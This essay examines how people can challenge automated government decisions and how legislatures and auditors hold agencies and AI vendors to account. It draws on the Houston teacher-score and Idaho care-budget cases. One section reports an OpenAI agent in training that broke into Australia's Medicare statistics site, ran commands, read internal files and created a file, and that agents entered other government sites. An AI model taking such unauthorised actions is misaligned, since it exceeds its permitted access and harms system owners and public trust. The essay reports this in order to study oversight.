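Officials with formal authority to override software may be unable to use it well in a busy office. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes Polish employment advisers who could override software that sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from their organisations often kept them from doing so effectively. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, but the effectiveness of such a rule depends on the same working conditions.

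### Correcting, appealing and complaining

British and EU law lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. The US Privacy Act gives citizens and permanent residents a similar right over many federal records. Correcting the data does not by itself reverse a refusal, so a person who has been refused also needs to appeal.

An appeal on the merits is often an affected person's best option because he does not have to prove anything about AI. A British benefits tribunal can look at the medical evidence afresh and replace the decision. If he waits for the agency to explain its software first, he may miss the deadline. He generally has one month to ask for the reconsideration that comes before a tribunal appeal, while an agency may take a month to answer a challenge under the automated-decision rules, and two more if the case is complex.

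An ombudsman can investigate problems that an appeal may not cover, such as misleading advice or long delays, but can usually only recommend compensation. Data protection regulators can order changes and impose fines. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 over automated refusals of credit card applications, but German law generally does not allow such fines against public authorities.

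### Whether individuals can enforce M-25-21

M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding on federal benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not follow them. Agencies must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate".

Individuals can't enforce the memo's requirements directly. According to a footnote, the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and "does not create rights or obligations for the public". An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice that would seriously impede critical operations, and can exempt limited pilots by certifying them. A person harmed by a federal decision has to rely on the appeal rights in the statute governing the benefit, on general administrative law or on the Constitution. The memo could still help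 as evidence, because agencies must publish summaries of their waivers.

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores from SAS, a private software company. SAS's program compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test results with the state average. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores. SAS treated the program as a trade secret and would not disclose it even to the district, which did not check the scores.

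The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The US Constitution bars states from taking away property, which can include a secure job, without due process (a fair procedure with a real chance to respond). Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the due process claim to go ahead because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). The union's expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher.

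Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were irrational. The district could use a crude measure, but it could not base dismissals on one that nobody could check. He wrote that the right remedy was to overturn the policy, not to make SAS reveal its secrets.

The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to stop using the scores and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The AFT, a national teachers' union, said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

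### Idaho's care budgets

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho built the algorithm itself, but a contractor's assessors supplied the inputs, partly from a publisher's copyrighted test. The software set yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who received care outside institutions. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. After the state changed the formula in July 2011, many budgets fell. The letters telling people their new budgets gave no reason for the cut, according to Midpage's *K.W. ex rel. D*.

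Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not trigger a right to a hearing, but the federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). A year later, Judge Lynn Winmill held that the budget tool was unreliable enough to violate due process (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2016). The state had started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 to build the tool. Officials estimated that the budget would be too low for up to 10% or 15% of people, but they had never checked.

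Before Idaho abolished human review, staff could reconsider the tool's figures, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. That percentage overstates how often the tool was wrong if people mainly sought reconsideration when they had a good case, but it still shows how valuable the review was.

Winmill ordered Idaho to plan regular tests, write clear standards for appeals, give reasons and make sure each person had a suitable representative. The state had kept the publisher's test booklet out of appeal hearings. Winmill ruled that the risk of error outweighed the possible harm to the publisher and suggested showing only the relevant pages under a protective order.

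Replacing the system has been slow despite the victory. The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the claimants, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state agreed to develop a new system in 2016 but has yet to introduce a fair one. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### How far the cases apply to language models

Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, and the Houston judge decided only that the claim could proceed. But the reasoning depends on what people stood to lose and whether they could find errors, not on the kind of software, so it should also apply when an agency cuts someone's benefit because of a language model's summary. It is less certain to apply to someone seeking a benefit for the first time, as the man was, because American courts protect existing benefits more firmly.

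He might also need less information than Houston's teachers did, because he can compare the summary with his medical file and point to the missing hospital stay without knowing anything about the model's code. A model's recommendation to refuse would be harder to check. Idaho's software produced a calculation that people could follow line by line, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer may have retired the version the agency used.

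To prevent such problems, Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary software for audits and court cases. It also requires vendors' software to be "delivered to, and safeguarded by, the department". Departments that rent a language model would find that requirement hard to meet, because the developer normally keeps the weights.

The Idaho rulings are also relevant to models that only draft letters. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes Winmill criticizing a notice for listing factors that "may have affected" a budget without identifying which ones did. A model could easily write a well-worded refusal with the same fault, or give a reason the caseworker never considered.

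Courts may be more tolerant when a tool is only one of several factors in a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a risk score calculated by a secret method in sentencing because the score did not determine the result. Houston's school district also argued that its scores were only one factor, but Judge Smith did not believe it because the district had set targets for removing low-scoring teachers. Someone who challenges an AI summary would therefore need similar evidence of how officials use it, most of which the agency holds.

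### When an agency says no decision was made

The Government Digital Service wrote "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool" in the appeals section of GOV.UK Chat's transparency record. Most of the rights above depend on a decision, so they would not apply to a wrong answer from the chatbot. Canada's directive also excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites, but it covers one that recommends a course of action to officers. In the United States, M-25-21 can apply even when a human oversees the decision, but it does not apply if the agency concludes that the AI's output was not a principal basis for the decision.

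People can still lose money by acting on such a tool's answers. The claimant who missed her deadline because of an assistant's wrong answer could appeal the refusal, but she would probably lose. If a chatbot's wrong answer convinces someone that they do not qualify, they may never apply, and they would then have no refusal to appeal.

Agencies can reasonably reply that GOV.UK Chat is meant to restate published guidance, which users can check. Leaflets and helplines can also mislead people, and nobody can appeal against a leaflet. People can still appeal any later decision about a benefit in the normal way. Allowing formal appeals against every chatbot answer would be expensive and might lead agencies to withdraw a service that many people find useful.

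This is a good argument against formal appeals, but not against every remedy. An error in a leaflet is likely to come to light because everyone gets the same text, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may be seen by only one person. GDS describes GOV.UK Chat's answers as "personalised". Since GDS already stores the conversations, it could give users a dated copy on request. Departments could then accept a wrong answer as a good reason for a late claim, where the law allows late claims.

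The reply is weaker for tools that staff use to assess people. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling might not cover the man's case, because a summary is different from a score, but it shows that leaving the last step to someone else does not always avoid the rules on automated decisions.

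An agency that says its staff make the decisions could publish how often they depart from the tool's recommendations. A low rate could mean that staff defer to the tool or that its recommendations are good. To find out, the agency could have other caseworkers decide a sample of the same cases from the full files, without seeing the tool's output, and compare the results.

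## What legislatures and auditors can do

A legislature can demand the agency records that an affected person usually can't get, and an auditor can check them. But most of their powers apply to the agency rather than directly to the company that trained the model.

| Tool | Who has to respond | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | The minister | Days to weeks |
| Committee inquiry | Ministers and officials, and companies within reach of a summons | Weeks to months |
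| Order for documents | The government | A set deadline, often missed |
| Audit | The agency, and often its contractors | Months to more than a year |
| Inspector general (United States) | The agency, and contractors that receive a subpoena for records | Weeks for a warning, months for a full report |
| Budget condition | Whoever receives the money | One budget cycle |
| Legislation | Anyone the law covers, including developers | Often a year or more |

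### Questions, letters and summonses

A British MP can put a written question to a minister without the government's permission and usually gets an answer within a week or two. But the answer can't contain more than the department knows. In November 2026, the government replied that it keeps no central record of the models departments use. The department's suppliers also have no duty to answer the question.

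Committees can question companies directly. British select committees have a formal power to send for "persons, papers and records" but can do little in practice to enforce it. In Australia, refusing a summons can be a contempt of Parliament, punishable by a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company or six months in prison for an individual. Neither country can easily enforce a summons against an executive who stays in California. In 2018 the House of Commons obtained internal Facebook documents from an American software executive, but only because he was visiting London with copies on his laptop.

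The US Congress is much better placed, since the largest developers are American and defying a subpoena is a crime. But the majority party decides whether to issue one. In August 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold hearings with the companies' chief executives under oath. They also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, and 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI. Members of the minority can't convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), so the companies could ignore the letters' deadline without breaking any law.

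Members of the minority party can still ask questions at hearings the majority calls, and they can write to agencies. Representative Shontel Brown's *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026) describes how she used a hearing to press for stronger federal oversight of AI and better cybersecurity. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking him to explain the Pentagon's agreement with xAI, announced days after the company's chatbot, Grok, posted praise of Hitler. Her letter put the objections on record, but the administration still expanded its use of Grok.

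### Orders to produce documents

Australian parliaments can order the government to hand over documents and make them public, a power they inherited from the House of Commons. The Point (2026) credits one such order with creating AusTender, the website that lists federal contracts. A Senate order in force since July 2001 requires agencies to publish lists of their contracts and disclose any confidentiality provisions (Parliament of Australia, *Orders for documents*). It applies to contracts worth A$100,000 or more, so a free trial or an American-style one-dollar licence would fall below the threshold.

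The Centre for Public Integrity (2025), an Australian think tank, calls these orders one of the most powerful tools for getting government information. Ministers often comply late or only in part. Opposition senator Dean Smith moved more than 30 orders over a year. By his count, 20 were late, 11 were only partly met and three were still outstanding. One return took 130 days. Smith has a political interest in the tally, but anyone can check the dates.

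A minister can also resist a request for documents by saying it is too large. Egan's *Aged Care Minister Sam Rae offers “private briefing”* reports that when Senator Fatima Payman sought documents on aged-care technology spending, the minister replied three days after the deadline that the request covered 130,000 pages and would take thousands of hours. He offered a private briefing instead. A briefing may inform one senator, but it gives the public and auditors nothing to read. A narrower request, such as one for the contract and latest test results of a single AI tool, would be much harder to refuse on these grounds.

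### Audits and inspectors general

Auditors can see more than most politicians because they have legal rights to records and the time to read them. Britain's National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, can obtain relevant documents from departments' contractors and subcontractors. It can examine whether a government chatbot is good value, but it may not question the merits of the policy behind it. Australia's auditor-general can require information from any person and audit some contractors' performance directly.

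In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can generally examine a contractor's records that relate directly to a negotiated federal contract above a set value. "Other transaction" agreements worth more than $5 million must normally give it similar access, so the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies may be more open to auditors than to the public. This requirement exempts companies that have no other recent agreement allowing government audits, which could include a developer new to federal work. It is also unclear how much access GAO would have to the records of a developer whose model an agency uses through Amazon Bedrock, because that developer may have no role in the agency's contract.

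The NAO's findings go to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that questions senior officials about spending. The NAO published a study of AI in government in March 2024, and the committee followed with its own report in March 2025. The committee found that the government had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025, and it warned about relying on a small number of large technology suppliers. The number of records has since grown almost fivefold, probably in part because of the committee's criticism, although the records were already compulsory.

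US agencies also have inspectors general, who investigate from inside the agency but report to both its head and Congress. They can subpoena contractors' documents, and can issue a warning before they finish an investigation. In January 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general issued such a warning about two chat tools, including Microsoft's Copilot, that clinicians could use with patient information. The department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks to patients. The warning concerned the department's procedures, which an inspector can examine without access to the model.

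Inspectors general are only as independent as presidents allow. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

### Budgets and statutes

Legislatures can attach conditions to money, such as by withholding part of an agency's budget until it publishes its error rates. The best-known recent attempt to apply such conditions to AI would have reduced oversight. In 2025 US senators considered making some federal funding depend on states agreeing not to regulate AI, then voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Conditions on spending also have little force when the product is nearly free. An agency would lose little if it gave up its budget for a 47-cent licence, so Congress would have to restrict the use of the product itself.

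The defence act is a more dependable route because Congress passes one every year. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems. It also required the department to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses, and to produce a common method for doing so by June 2027. The ban took effect quickly and was easy to define. The assessment method could be more useful to officials choosing between American models, but it is due two years after the Pentagon signed its agreements with four developers. The act did not settle whether a vendor may forbid particular military uses, a question the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over within weeks.

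### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

An incident in Australia tested several of these tools within a few months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the agent was running in the company's own training and evaluation. It was not part of any government deployment, and Services Australia, which runs the site, had no part in the test.

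OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare site on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Canberra.

The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the site's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or login details. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, calling the impact "relatively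 minor" because the data were aggregated statistics. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but the official accounts support only the term "non-public".

The public learned of the incident 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 55 days to notice and document it, which it did by 12 August while reviewing old training runs, and another 29 days to tell Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it 13 days later in New York, on the evening of 23 September (24 September in Australia).

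On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later. Services Australia began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It told the national cyber security centre the same day, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Albanese had good reason to criticise OpenAI's delay and its choice of mailbox, but his government was also slow to pass on the news.

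Much of this detail is public because of a request from Senator Fatima Payman, who had been refused the aged-care documents. In response, Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament on 23 November. The messages also show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before ministers were ready to. That is a normal concern for a press office, but it is in tension with the prime minister's statement that the government was giving the public the facts as soon as possible.

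Two parliamentary inquiries took up the incident. A Senate inquiry chaired by the Greens asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear, but a joint committee led by the governing Labor Party had not done so at that point (Stan, 2026, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*). Altman declined to attend the joint committee's hearing on 6 October, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

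Kwon apologised, but the facts he gave the committee were more useful. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian federal and state websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he accepted that it should have given a partial warning sooner.

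Six days later the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That condition would give the government some bargaining power over companies that want to build there, but it would not have stopped this agent, which OpenAI was running elsewhere.

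On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own officials. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) went further than the article's text. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it set no rule or start date. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government did not release the review's findings. Five months after the break-in, Australia had an apology, a detailed public timeline and a plan for legislation in 2027, but developers had no new duties.

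### What a customer contract could have required

A government that buys from OpenAI could ask for more disclosure in its contract. GSA's clause gives a contractor 72 hours to report a material violation. But if an internal test model broke into an unrelated website, that would probably not violate the clause, because the government did not buy that model and no government data passed through it.

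An additional contract term could cover the gap by requiring the vendor to report any unauthorised access to the customer government's systems by any of its models, including unreleased ones, within 72 hours of discovering it. The vendor would also have to keep the agent's logs and call a named security office that is open all night. If OpenAI had owed Australia that duty from 12 August, officials would have known by 15 August, 26 days before the email.

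The contract would not have helped during the first 55 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who thought the main lesson was how slowly both OpenAI and the government detected the incident. A contract could require a vendor to monitor its test agents as they run and to block them from government addresses. But a developer that sells nothing to the government could cause the same damage and would have no contract to bind it. A statute is the better tool here, and it should meet less resistance than usual because both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

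### The research chair who joined Anthropic

Legislators also have to watch the people who move between governments and their suppliers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was taking a job at Anthropic. He intended to remain as ARIA's chair. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so Parliament was one of the few bodies that could get answers about the arrangement.

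Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister two days later. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the post "a global lobbying role" and saw "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, what would stop Clifford sharing commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions. She promised to publish the reply.

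Clifford resigned as chair two days after the letter, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The timing suggests that the criticism mattered, though the announcement had also attracted attention.

In his answer on 18 September, the science minister, Chris McDonald, disclosed that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had agreed in August that he could stay, provided he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). The public therefore did not know for more than a month that the chair of a research funder was about to join an AI company. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November to help with the handover, under stricter terms. During that period, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

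These terms are sensible, and an outright ban on partnerships is easier to check than one person's recusal. But McDonald did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage, which was the question most relevant to future cases. He did ask officials to look at strengthening the department's rules. Nothing in the letters suggests that Clifford misused information or favoured Anthropic.

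### What lobbying records show

British law would not necessarily have made Clifford's lobbying visible either. The statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own employees. Australia's federal register has the same gap. American law covers in-house lobbyists and requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, nearly seven times its total for 2023. Those reports list bills and agencies but not what anyone said to an official.

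Released emails show some of OpenAI's contact with Australian officials. In messages from May 2025 released by PM&C, the prime minister's department, an advisory firm sought a meeting for OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and a senior official replied that he and his superior would both like to attend. Emails released by DISR (2026), the industry department, show that OpenAI sent officials its draft publicity the night before a joint event in December 2025. The company had removed the space for a government quotation. None of this is improper, but it shows that OpenAI knew which officials to contact about an announcement, nine months before it reported a security breach to a public mailbox.

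Officials and companies can also share a permanent communication channel. CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* (2026) reports that AI executives and US health officials used a government-run Slack workspace to plan a campaign encouraging people to manage their medical records through apps. Such collaboration can speed up a project, but a legislator who looked only at lobbying reports would learn very little about how the two sides worked together.

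### Secrecy, expertise, speed and majorities

Secrecy limits legislators most in military and intelligence work. Some members can get classified briefings, but they can't repeat what they learn, so voters have to trust them. In the Medicare case, Australian ministers had less reason for secrecy. Officials had presumably fixed the weakness by November. The government could have removed technical details from the review and published its findings about who was told what.

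Both government departments and the committees that oversee them are short of technical experts. The Public Accounts Committee found that about half the digital and data jobs the British civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled, and committees have far fewer specialists than departments do. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Committees can still ask good questions without knowing how a model works. Onwurah's questions about Clifford needed no technical knowledge, and neither did the questions that established when OpenAI notified Services Australia.

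Audits are the most thorough of these tools but can't keep up with the market. The one-dollar offers, for example, came too late for GAO to examine closely in its April 2026 study. An auditor could shorten the delay by issuing early warnings, as the Veterans Affairs inspector general did, and publishing the full report later.

A government with a secure majority can usually block the most uncomfortable inquiries. Labor does not control the Australian Senate, which is largely why senators can order documents and hold an inquiry that ministers did not choose. The British government normally has a majority in the Commons and can vote down a similar order. But party loyalty is not absolute. Onwurah and Jo Briskey, whose joint committee asked for independent experts inside AI companies, both belong to their countries' governing parties.

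A legislature can also require disclosure before a scandal gives the majority a reason to resist it. The Australian Senate's 2001 order on contracts has worked this way for 25 years, without a new vote each time. A similar order could require every agency to list the AI models it uses, their suppliers and the date each model was last tested, whatever the contract is worth.
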